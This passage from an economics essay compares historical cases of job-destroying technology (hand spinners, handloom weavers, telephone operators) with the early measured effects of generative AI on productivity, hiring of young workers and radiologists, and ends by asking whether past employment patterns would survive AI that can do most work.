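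If Allen is right, early industrialisation is a precedent for machines enriching their owners at workers' expense, but Crafts argues that wages grew slowly mostly because productivity did. He also points out that Britain's rapid population growth would have cut wages by about a quarter by 1820 if it had affected them as it did in earlier centuries. Both accept that the average worker's living standards improved very little in two generations, and Crafts calls the effect of machines on some workers devastating.

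### Hand spinning

Before the factories, spinning wool, flax and cotton into yarn probably employed more people in Britain than any other work outside farming. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that it employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8 per cent of the population. Nearly all were women, with some children. An earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, estimated that spinning employed up to 20 per cent of all women and children. Merchants paid by the piece, and women could spin at home in the months when farms had no work for them.

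In the early eighteenth century, it took more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton. Workers using Samuel Crompton's spinning mule needed about 2,000 hours in 1780, and those using power-assisted mules needed about 300 by 1795. Machines took over cotton spinning first, then wool and flax. Spinners attacked some of the machines in the 1770s, and a 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines.

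Nobody counted the unemployed, so Schneider used more than 200 written descriptions of local work. Around 1770 the writer Arthur Young toured England and found spinning in more than half of the places he gave information on, with plenty of work for women. In 1834 a royal commission on poor relief asked parishes about women's employment, and 1,563 replied. About 34 per cent reported little or irregular work, 14 per cent none, and 19 per cent seasonal work, a group that partly overlaps with the first. Schneider also compared the places in both sources. In Young's time only one was short of work for women, and more than 40 per cent had spinning. By 1834 none reported spinning, and half had little or irregular work.

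The 1834 replies cannot show how much of the shortage of work spinning machines caused, because threshing machines had also taken away winter work and farming had been depressed after the Napoleonic Wars. But several parishes named the loss of spinning without being asked about it.

The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond wrote in 1919 that growing trade soon absorbed the displaced spinners, many of them in weaving. Employment figures do not support this for the country as a whole. Cotton handloom weaving gained about 200,000 workers between 1780 and 1820, less than a third of the number who had been spinning, and much of the growth was in Lancashire. Factory spinning did not absorb the rest either. In 1851 the textile factories employed less than 1 per cent of the population in the jobs the new machines had created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. The Hammonds' account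 probably fits the cotton districts much better than the farming counties.

The loss of spinning jobs barely appears in national employment records, because the first proper occupational censuses came later and counted women's work badly. Schneider thinks the loss of these jobs helped create the male-breadwinner household, and that women's paid employment did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. If so, part of the twentieth-century rise in women's employment made up for work lost earlier to machines.

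### Handloom weaving

Cheap yarn from the spinning machines created a boom for the weavers who turned it into cloth. The table combines figures from Acemoglu and Johnson, Crafts, and Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017).

| Year | Cotton handloom weavers | Weekly pay (old pence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1770 | no figure | 75 |
| 1780 | 37,000 | no figure |
| 1792 | 95,000 | no figure |
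| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 |
| 1830 | 240,000 | 75 |
| 1850 | 43,000 | no figure |

Weavers' pay peaked at 276 pence a week in 1805, more than twice what cotton factories paid. By 1820 weavers earned a fifth less than factory workers, whose pay had stayed at about 120 pence. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Observers with no sympathy for the weavers described the same collapse as the weavers themselves, who were petitioning for help at the time and had reason to exaggerate.

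Most of the fall in handloom weavers' pay came too early for the power loom to be the whole explanation, though many accounts blame it. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Even if each did the work of three weavers, they would have woven only about 15 per cent of cotton cloth in 1820. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so high pay had drawn in tens of thousands of newcomers, who then competed for work when wartime conditions ended. Power looms did most of their damage later, as their number reached at least 100,000 by 1833 and their share of cotton cloth rose from about 5 per cent in 1815 to 95 per cent in 1845.

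Allen argues that the weavers' high pay in the good years helped cause their ruin. Early power looms were clumsy and expensive, and worth using only where they saved costly labour, so high pay made it worthwhile to develop them sooner. He makes the same argument about spinning machines, but Humphries and Schneider, who reconstructed hand spinners' earnings from piece rates, dispute that spinners were well paid.

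Scholars differ on why 240,000 people were still weaving by hand in 1830, for less than a third of the 1805 wage. Some historians stress independence, since weavers worked at home with their families, chose their own hours, and often thought of the mill as a place for pauper children. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the lack of alternatives. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, and preferred women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Weavers with no better offer worked longer as rates fell, which added to the supply of cloth and pushed rates down further.

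### Ricardo on machinery

David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, first thought that machinery was good for every class. In 1819 he told Parliament that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labor". In 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles*, saying he had changed his mind.

His argument uses an employer with £20,000 of capital, of which £7,000 is buildings and tools and £13,000 is the food and other necessities he pays his workers for a year. The workers produce £15,000 worth of necessities, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves £2,000 of profit for the employer to consume. One year he sets half of them to building a machine. They produce a machine worth £7,500, and the other half produce only £7,500 worth of necessities. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left to pay wages.

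The employer is no poorer, since £7,000, £7,500 and £5,500 still add up to £20,000. If the machine keeps his profit at £2,000 a year, he has no reason to regret building it. But he can now employ only 42 per cent as many workers at the old wage. The example shows that an employer who looks only at profit can gain from a machine that reduces both total output and the demand for labour.

Ricardo qualified this conclusion. He had assumed that employers adopt a machine suddenly and pay for it out of the wage fund. In practice, he wrote, inventions arrive gradually and are mostly paid for out of new savings, and cheaper goods let owners save more and hire again. He opposed discouraging machinery because that would send capital abroad. Modern economists do not think that a fixed stock of goods sets the amount available for wages, but his central point does not need that assumption. In the task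 model too, a machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker can raise profits and lower total pay.

Why Ricardo changed his mind is uncertain. John Barton, who wrote about the condition of labourers, had put a similar argument to him in 1817, and Ricardo had rejected it. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore suspect that events persuaded him. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on poor relief while the weavers' pay was collapsing. That August, troops in Manchester attacked a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people, many of them weavers, who were demanding political reform. This evidence is circumstantial, though, and in his chapter Ricardo argues from the arithmetic of capital and does not discuss the weavers' distress.

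Acemoglu and Johnson combine Ricardo's argument with that of the historian E. P. Thompson, who described in the 1960s how factories took away workers' control over their own time. In Britain before 1832, fewer than one man in ten could vote. For a long time the law barred workers from combining to raise pay, while factory owners agreed not to hire people who had quit a neighbouring mill. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers benefit from machines only if technology also creates new tasks for them and they have enough power to claim part of the gains. They date both changes mainly to after 1850. Crafts thinks new tasks spread earlier, citing a rise in the number of lower-middle-class families from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846.

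### The telephone operators

Records of the early nineteenth century rarely follow individuals, so historians usually cannot tell what became of a particular spinner or weaver. They can use American censuses to trace a later group, telephone operators. In 1920 a caller spoke to an operator, usually a young woman, who connected the call by plugging a wire into a board. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was the country's largest employer. Over the next 20 years it replaced most local operators in over half of the network with dial telephones and mechanical switches.

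Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used differences in when cities switched to dial telephone service. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not until March 1939. They studied 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940, and checked that young women's employment had been moving in parallel across cities beforehand.

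Family trees that genealogists had posted online made it possible to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, including women who had changed their names on marriage. The table compares operators whose city switched with those whose city did not, after allowing for how similar women in the same neighbourhoods fared.

| Outcome ten years later | Effect of the switch |
|---|---|
| Still an operator for a telephone company | 8 percentage points less likely |
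| In work, all ages | 4 points less likely |
| In work, aged over 25 at the start | 7 points less likely |
| In a lower-paying occupation, if working | 10 points more likely |
| Typical pay in her occupation, if working | about 5% lower |

Older operators lost the most because they were more likely to have made a career of the job. In places that did not switch, about four in ten operators over 25 were still operators a decade later, compared with fewer than one in five under 21. Displaced women were more likely to have moved away, and few found other work in the telephone industry. A Labor Department survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that 18 were back with the company a year later and 33 worked elsewhere, many for less money.

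Young women who reached working age after the switch fared much better. The number working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent, which removed nearly 2 per cent of all jobs held by young white women born in America, the group AT&T hired. Yet their employment rate did not fall. More became typists and secretaries, and more took lower-paid jobs serving food. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of a general fall in young women's wages, although wage data for the period are thin.

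Local employment recovered because new entrants could easily choose a different career. A girl leaving school in 1930 had not spent ten years learning the switchboard, and could learn to type instead. Employers had work for her, and most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed secretaries before. A 30-year-old operator had experience that only a telephone company would pay for, and the new office jobs were largely entry-level. But about 40 per cent of operators left every year anyway, so there were too few long-serving women to pull down a city's employment rate.

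The recovery was weaker where fewer firms could use young women's labour, in manufacturing towns and during the Depression. The study also covers a favourable case, since operators were about 2 per cent of working women and offices across the country were hiring. The study cannot show what would have happened if typing had been automated in the same decade.

### What made adjustment cheaper or costlier

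Slow adoption gives a trade time to shrink through retirement. AT&T's engineers began to recommend mechanical switching in 1917, but the last exchange did not change over until 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross, explains that the change took so long because nearly every other part of the business had grown up around the operators. The company had to redesign numbering, equipment and billing before it could automate even a narrow task. Within each city, though, the switch was abrupt, and this hurt career operators.

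Handloom weaving shrank too fast for retirement to absorb the losses. It lost more than 80 per cent of its workers between 1830 and 1850, whereas retirement after 40-year careers would have removed about half. At least 70,000 weavers either had to find other work or died before old age. Retirement can shrink a trade without displacing workers only if young people stop joining, but the number of weavers rose by nearly a third between 1806 and 1820, while pay fell by more than half.

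People who lose a job suddenly tend to do worse than those who can stay in their jobs until they retire. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs when firms shrank in the early 1980s. Several years later, these workers still earned about 25 per cent less than they would have otherwise. Much of an experienced worker's value comes from knowing one employer's business, and a new employer will not pay for that knowledge.

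Distance made the loss of spinning work harder to bear. Spinners lived all over Britain, while the factories clustered in the north. Farm wages rose faster in the north than in the south between 1770 and 1860, so many families would have been better off financially if they had moved. But poor relief in many southern parishes topped up the wages of men who stayed, and married women could seldom move for work on their own.

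More schooling prepared many women in the generation after the telephone operators for office work as the switchboards closed. American women born in 1890 had just over eight years of education on average, and those born in 1925 had nearly eleven. This could do little for women who had already left school, and retraining adults brings a smaller return because they have fewer working years in which to recover the cost.

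### The labour share since 1900

Even on Allen's estimates, the British labour share had returned to its late eighteenth-century level by about 1900. Labour shares in the rich countries held steady or rose for most of the following century, and many economists came to treat a constant labour share as a law of growth. British real wages grew about 15-fold between 1800 and the 2010s, according to Lewis.

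Workers' share of income has fallen since about 1980 in most countries with good data. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated that the share of corporate income going to workers worldwide fell by about five percentage points in the 35 years to 2012. In American businesses outside farming, workers' share stayed above 60 per cent from the 1940s to 2000, and was about 54 per cent in 2025. By one well-known estimate, about a third of the American decline up to 2012 comes from the way statisticians divide the income of the self-employed between pay and profit.

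Economists disagree about why labour's share of income fell. Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute about half of the fall to cheaper equipment. Their explanation requires the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers to be above one, and most other studies put it below one. Lewis suggests that robots could raise it, as driverless cars would in the taxi trade. Acemoglu and Restrepo emphasise the automation of tasks, and others point to imports, weaker unions or firms' power over prices. Autor and Salomons's industry estimates are consistent with an effect of technology but do not explain why the fall was fastest after 2000.

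Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) compares recent American decades with early industrial Britain because both had new technology, stagnant pay for typical workers and high profits. The fall in labour's share of income explains only part of the American stagnation. Output per hour has more than doubled since 1980, so average pay could still have nearly doubled even with a fall in the share from 63 to 54 per cent. Typical workers' pay rose much less, mainly because a growing part of total pay went to the highest-paid workers.

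### Technology or power

The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank partly funded by trade unions, argues that policy and employers' power explain most of this divergence. Since 1979 only the best-paid tenth of American workers have had wage growth close to productivity growth. Over the same period unions shrank, Congress let inflation erode the minimum wage, and governments tolerated high unemployment.

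Whether a fall in one group's pay is evidence of technological change depends on how labour markets work. In a competitive market, an employer who underpays loses staff at once, so the fall must reflect a change in supply or demand, and technology is the obvious candidate. But changing jobs is hard, since it can mean a new commute, new childcare and, in the United States, new health insurance. Employers can therefore pay workers less than they add to output. The size of that gap depends on unions, laws and how easily workers can find another job, so pay can also fall when any of these change.

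The institute's best evidence is from the late 1990s, when the internet spread, productivity growth sped up, and wages rose for most workers because unemployment was very low. This shows that rapid technical change need not hold wages down. It is weaker evidence about automation in particular, because the internet also created a lot of new work.

Acemoglu and Johnson agree that power matters but think the kind of technology matters too. According to MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, automation since 1980 has lowered the real wages of the workers it affected. A general loss of bargaining power does not easily explain why people who specialised in automated tasks lost more than others. But the two causes are hard to separate, because unions weakened most in the factories that automated most.

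Handloom weavers' cash pay nearly quadrupled between 1770 and 1805, rising far more than prices. Strong demand for their work was enough to raise their pay, even though most weavers had no vote and Parliament had banned trade unions in 1799. The disagreement leads to different policy proposals. The Economic Policy Institute would strengthen unions and keep unemployment low, and sees little use in labour policies aimed specifically at AI. Acemoglu and Johnson would also steer research towards tools that give people new tasks.

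Bargaining for higher wages can also speed up displacement once a machine can do the job. In 1808 Parliament rejected a minimum wage for cotton weavers. Power looms were still rare, and a legal minimum might have kept the weavers from undercutting one another, though it might also have eliminated some jobs. By the 1830s it would have given manufacturers another reason to buy power looms.

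## AI's measured effects on productivity and jobs so far

Economists have only four years of data on the effects of generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Historians, by contrast, can follow handloom weavers and telephone operators from the first machines to the last workers. Since ChatGPT's release, American productivity has grown faster than in the 2010s, unemployment has stayed low, and young people have found it harder to get hired in some office jobs. Economists disagree about how much AI had to do with any of this.

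### The official figures

The productivity figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and cover American businesses outside farming. The job figures are also the bureau's, as copied in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

| Measure | Latest figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, year to the third quarter of 2026 | +2.4% | 2.2% a year since 1947 |
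| Output per hour, since late 2019 | +2.3% a year | 1.5% a year, 2007–2019 |
| Hours worked, year to the third quarter of 2026 | +0.2% | +0.4% a year since late 2019 |
| Labour share, third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% | lowest since the series began in 1947 |
| Unemployment rate, November 2026 | 4.0% | 3.6% in November 2022 |
| Share of people aged 16 and over in work, November 2026 | 59.3% | about 60% in November 2022 |

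Productivity growth is faster than in the 2010s but close to its post-war average. In the third quarter, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent while hours did not change, as might happen in a burst of automation. But the bureau's first estimate for that quarter was 3.6 per cent, so a single quarter is weak evidence. The gains have come mostly from outside manufacturing, where output per hour has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year since 2019. That would fit a technology used mainly in offices, but it would also fit the growth of online shopping.

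Hiring has weakened. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The monthly estimate has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs, so the shortfall may mean little. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation.

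### How much of the productivity growth came from AI

Output per hour is now about 5 per cent higher than it would be if it had kept growing at its 2007–2019 rate. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July that AI had contributed perhaps half a percentage point in total since 2019 (Feng 2026, *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*). That is about a tenth of the improvement. In November, Furman (2026) called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*.

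Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They think the pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and they note that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. In February he argued that productivity had begun to take off, after growth doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). His argument rests on a "J-curve", in which measured productivity dips while firms reorganise around a new technology and the gains come later. Furman sees some of this too. He told Yicai that some firms are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI, that most have not started in earnest, and that perhaps a tenth have made large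 gains.

Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, takes a position between the two. He argues that AI may not have started the acceleration, but becomes a more plausible cause the longer it lasts. He also notes that if growth rose from 1.5 to 2.2 per cent a year and stayed there, GDP per person after a decade would be 7 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. By comparison, productivity grew by nearly 3 per cent a year during the boom of 1995 to 2004.

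Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) has been less encouraging than growth in output per hour. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that output per hour grew by about 2.5 per cent in the year to early 2026. The San Francisco Fed's measure of TFP, which removes the effect of working the same people and equipment harder, grew by 0.07 per cent. If that is right, workers produced more mainly because they had more equipment or worked it harder. But Fortune (2026) reported that output per hour also began to pull ahead of TFP in about mid-1996, early in the computer boom, so flat TFP does not rule out a boom that is only starting.

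Experiments on individual workers show much larger effects. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, reports productivity gains from generative AI of 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 per cent in workplaces. More than 70 per cent of the experiments tested simple, well-defined tasks. Such gains become much smaller when averaged over an economy. If a third of workers use AI for a fifth of their work and need 20 per cent less time for that part, the total hours needed for the same output fall by 1/3 × 1/5 × 20 per cent, or 1.3 per cent. Output rises only if the workers use the time they save to produce something.

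For now, AI affects the economy more through spending than through efficiency. Americans are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. Furman ran the increase in this spending through the Federal Reserve's main economic model and estimated that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the equipment is imported. With the accompanying rise in share prices included, the estimated effect is to raise GDP by 0.6 per cent and lower the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

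That reduction equals about half a million jobs, so it could hide the loss of as many jobs to automation. It may also be temporary. In Furman's simulation, an end to the boom would lower growth by about half a percentage point in the following year.

### How fast AI has spread

People adopted generative AI faster than any earlier technology with comparable data, including the personal computer and the internet, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026). Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The internet took two years to reach about 20 per cent after it opened commercially, and the personal computer took three.

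Earlier machines spread far more slowly than AI. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, gave the example of factory electrification. Factories had been built around one large engine that drove every machine through belts, and electric motors paid off only when owners redesigned the building. In 1900, almost two decades after the first power stations, electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the power driving American factory machines. AI needs no new building, and a worker with a laptop can start using it the same day.

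A count of AI users gives equal weight to someone who drafts one email a week with AI and someone who hands over half their job to it. Estimates of use by firms vary widely with the question and the sample. About 17 per cent of American firms used AI in March 2026 in the Census Bureau's survey, whose sample is mostly small firms, while McKinsey had reported 88 per cent a few months earlier. Reorganising a company around AI could still take years, as it did when AT&T adopted mechanical switching. The fast spread of AI among users is good evidence that its effects could come sooner than those of electricity, but not that they have already come.

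### Employment as a whole

No study has found that AI has reduced total employment. The strongest evidence that its early effects were small comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, teachers and journalists, in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how these changed after ChatGPT's release for workers who used AI chatbots and those who didn't, and for workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't. Users saved about 3 per cent of their working time. The average effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects above 1 per cent. But these results cover only chatbots, and employers were just beginning to use AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own.

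The Budget Lab at Yale University looks for disruption across the whole economy. It uses the government's monthly household survey to calculate what share of workers would have to change occupation to restore the mix of jobs that existed when ChatGPT came out. In its first report, published in October 2025 and covering 33 months, the mix had changed only about one percentage point more than at the same stage of the internet's spread. Some of the change had begun before ChatGPT, when the mix started shifting faster after the pandemic.

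Workers' own accounts are consistent with this. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6 per cent had got a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion. Three per cent of American workers is about 5 million people, but employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. Workers also often don't know why they lost a job, and they can't report missing out on jobs that firms never advertised.

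Displacement is much clearer in online freelancing. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand fell by 20 to 50 per cent for work that AI does easily, such as writing and translation, while demand for AI-related work grew. Freelance clients buy single tasks and have no employment contract to end, so they can switch to AI immediately, which most employers can't do.

National statistics are poor at detecting small or recent effects. Suppose 2 million young people would normally work in the jobs most exposed to AI, and a fifth of those jobs disappeared. Even if none of the 400,000 people affected found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points, roughly the margin of error in a single month's figure. These statistics can therefore rule out mass unemployment caused by AI up to late 2026, but not the loss of several hundred thousand jobs.

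### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records can reveal smaller effects. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, which pays about one in six American workers. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compares employment in more and less exposed jobs within each age group. The latest version, from August 2026, has data up to June.

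Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service, was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less-exposed peers. For example, if employment in both groups had started at 100 and the less-exposed group had grown to 110, the exposed group would be at about 89, so the gap does not mean that 19 per cent of them lost their jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of displacement across the whole economy.

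The gap has grown since they first reported it in August 2025. By the same measure it was about 15 per cent in July 2025, according to a summary on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). Earlier versions reported declines of 13 and then 16 per cent, but those figures allowed for changes in each firm's overall hiring, so they are not directly comparable.

Several details resemble earlier episodes. As banks did with tellers, employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Job losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work. Autor and colleagues found a similar pattern for automating and augmenting inventions. But base pay did not fall, whereas the handloom weavers' pay did.

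AI has so far left experienced workers in their jobs and made it harder for newcomers to enter, whereas among telephone operators, experienced women lost most. Newcomers lose less than career operators did because they can still choose another career, but that requires other employers to be hiring, and few are.

### Other explanations for weak hiring of the young

The most common alternative explanation for the decline is the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, which totalled more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. Higher rates make firms postpone expansion, and firms that stop expanding cut their hiring of beginners first. In *The Trouble with Timing* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, which sells AI, argue that the decline came too early for AI to be the main cause. Nearly half of it had happened by June 2023, seven months after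 ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised their work around the chatbot. According to Axios' summary of their case, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), job prospects in the exposed occupations had started to worsen months before ChatGPT appeared.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect employment generally but do not explain why young people in AI-exposed jobs did much worse. Their August revision still shows the gap after allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. The timing objection is harder to answer, and they now accept that some of the divergence began before generative AI.

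A second possible explanation is that technology firms hired far more people during the pandemic than they turned out to need. The economist Ilian Mihov told Yicai that firms blaming AI for layoffs are using it as an excuse for correcting that mistake. Over-hiring probably explains part of the fall in programming jobs, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

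Two analyses from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis emphasize different causes of weak employment. *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) points to a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, in which firms keep their staff but create few vacancies, so people without jobs struggle to find them. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes 45 per cent of the fall in young workers' employment-to-population ratio, and a third of the rise in their unemployment, to AI's effect on demand for their work. The two are compatible if AI accounts for a large minority of the problem and the slow job market for the rest.

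National surveys give less support to the AI explanation. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* found that employment rates have lagged for young adults at every level of education, although AI is most useful in graduate work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the official household survey for the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates had not risen unusually compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

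A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager counts as employed, so the number of young people in exposed occupations can fall without unemployment rising. The household survey also reaches few recent graduates each month, which makes moderate effects hard to detect. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found is smaller when they allow for education, and larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They present it as an early indicator, not an estimate of what AI caused. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research says other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain. On this evidence, AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, but by less than 19 per cent.

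### The radiologists

Radiologists are in short supply, although Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that software would read medical scans better than doctors within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, the American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products that regulators have cleared, including tools that spot possible tumours, flag urgent scans and draft reports. The college calls the shortage of radiologists a crisis, and Chicago Booth Review reports that some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

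Hinton was largely right about the technology but wrong about the job, because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work. Radiologists also check findings against the patient's history, decide what is urgent, talk to other doctors and sign the report. A 2013 study of radiologists at Vancouver hospitals found that they spent about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. If software halves that, each radiologist saves 18 per cent of their hours, and demand has to grow by 22 per cent to keep them all busy (1 / 0.82 = 1.22). An ageing population needs many more scans, so growth of that size over a decade is not surprising.

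Mihov attributes some of the demand to AI, because a doctor with AI can read far more images. But ageing would have raised demand even without AI, much as deregulation helped to keep bank tellers in work. The radiologists' case shows that a profession can absorb a great deal of automation when demand is growing, but not that automation caused the growth.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu generalise from cases like this in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, discussed in Chicago Booth Review. They argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that the same person has to do. Forecasters who count the tasks AI can do, and treat the people who do them as replaceable, overlook what is lost when those tasks are separated. For example, a radiologist who did not read a scan would still have to study it before discussing it with a surgeon.

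The strength of this argument depends on how often work has to pass between the worker and AI. In a job of ten one-hour steps, for example, the worker might spend 40 minutes on each handoff, explaining what they want and checking the result.

| What AI does | Worker's own steps | Explaining and checking | Worker's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 h | none | 10 h |
| Five steps scattered through the job | 5 h | 3 h 20 min | 8 h 20 min |
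| Five steps in a row | 5 h | 40 min | 5 h 40 min |
| Nine steps in a row | 1 h | 40 min | 1 h 40 min |

In the second row, AI does half the steps but saves only a sixth of the worker's time. In the last row, one worker can do what six did before. AI agents that complete longer stretches of work therefore weaken the argument, even if they are no better at any single step, because they remove the handovers that kept the steps bundled together.

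The main uncertainty is how checking time grows with the length of the work. If every step still needed 40 minutes of checking, the worker in the last row would spend seven hours on the job instead of one hour and 40 minutes. Checking is quick where a test can show whether the result is right, as with much computer code, and slow where only an expert can tell. Some bundles also stay together because the law requires or the customer wants a person to be responsible, and better agents would not directly change that.

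Bundling also does more to preserve an occupation than to preserve the number of jobs in it. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Furman estimated that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the 35 people at the Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it. Many former colleagues objected. If he is right, the messy parts of the job, such as deciding which questions matter to a president, would protect only about ten of the 35 jobs unless the White House wanted three and a half times as much analysis.

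The 25 would include many of the juniors, whose work of gathering data, checking figures and drafting is easiest to separate from the rest. Juniors learned the senior jobs by doing that work. An office that stops hiring them saves money at once, while any shortage of experienced people would come years later and fall partly on other employers. Four years of payroll data are too few to show whether there will be a shortage.

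## Whether the pattern would survive AI that can do most work

Four years of data on chatbots and agents cannot show what would happen if AI, with robots where needed, could do most or all economically valuable tasks as well as people. Many economists call an AI that could do all of them artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People who expect employment to survive AGI mostly base their argument on the previous two centuries.

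### The inference from history

Their argument has four premises:

1. Output per hour has risen many times over since the eighteenth century.
2. The number of people in work rose too, and the share of people in work did not fall.
3. Population growth, shorter hours, higher sales of cheaper goods, spending on other industries and new kinds of work made this possible.
4. These mechanisms will keep working when AI can do most tasks.

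There is strong evidence that productivity and employment both rose, and good evidence for the five mechanisms, although economists dispute how much each contributed. The conclusion that this pattern will continue depends on the mechanisms still working. The historical record cannot be used to test whether they will, because in every past episode people could do most of the tasks that machines could not, including most of the new ones. For example, girls who could no longer become telephone operators became typists, because no machine could type a letter by itself.

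The record also holds fewer cases than two centuries might suggest. A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that a run of successes will continue at

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

If each of the past 200 years counts as a success, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 201/202, or 99.5 per cent, chance that the pattern continues. Counting three waves, in which machines took over muscle work, then factory routine, then clerical routine, gives 4/5, or 80 per cent. The smaller count is closer to the truth, because mechanisation in 1901 was much the same process as in 1900. Comparing countries adds little, since Britain, Japan and the United States largely adopted the same machines from one another. Both figures assume that the next wave will resemble the earlier ones, which is the point in dispute.

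### The mechanisms under advanced AI

| Mechanism | What it relied on | What changes if AI can do nearly every task |
|---|---|---|
| Population growth | Extra people did work that machines could not | Firms can add AI workers faster than families can raise children |
| Shorter hours | Hourly pay kept rising | People can afford shorter hours only if pay holds up or income comes from elsewhere |
| Higher sales of cheaper goods | Each extra unit needed some human work | Extra units need more machines |
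| Spending on other industries | Machines barely improved some industries | Few such industries may remain |
| New kinds of work | People were better than machines at the new tasks | AI may do the new tasks from the start |

Higher sales can save jobs only while production still needs some human work. If people still do 5 per cent of the work in making a product, sales have to rise 20-fold to keep the same number employed. Demand has grown by more than that before, as when Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold in the nineteenth century.

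Shorter hours could spread the remaining work. If the economy needed only a tenth of today's human hours, everyone could keep a job by working about three hours a week. But people cut their hours in the past because they were getting richer. If AI lowered hourly pay, the loss of income would make people want to work more.

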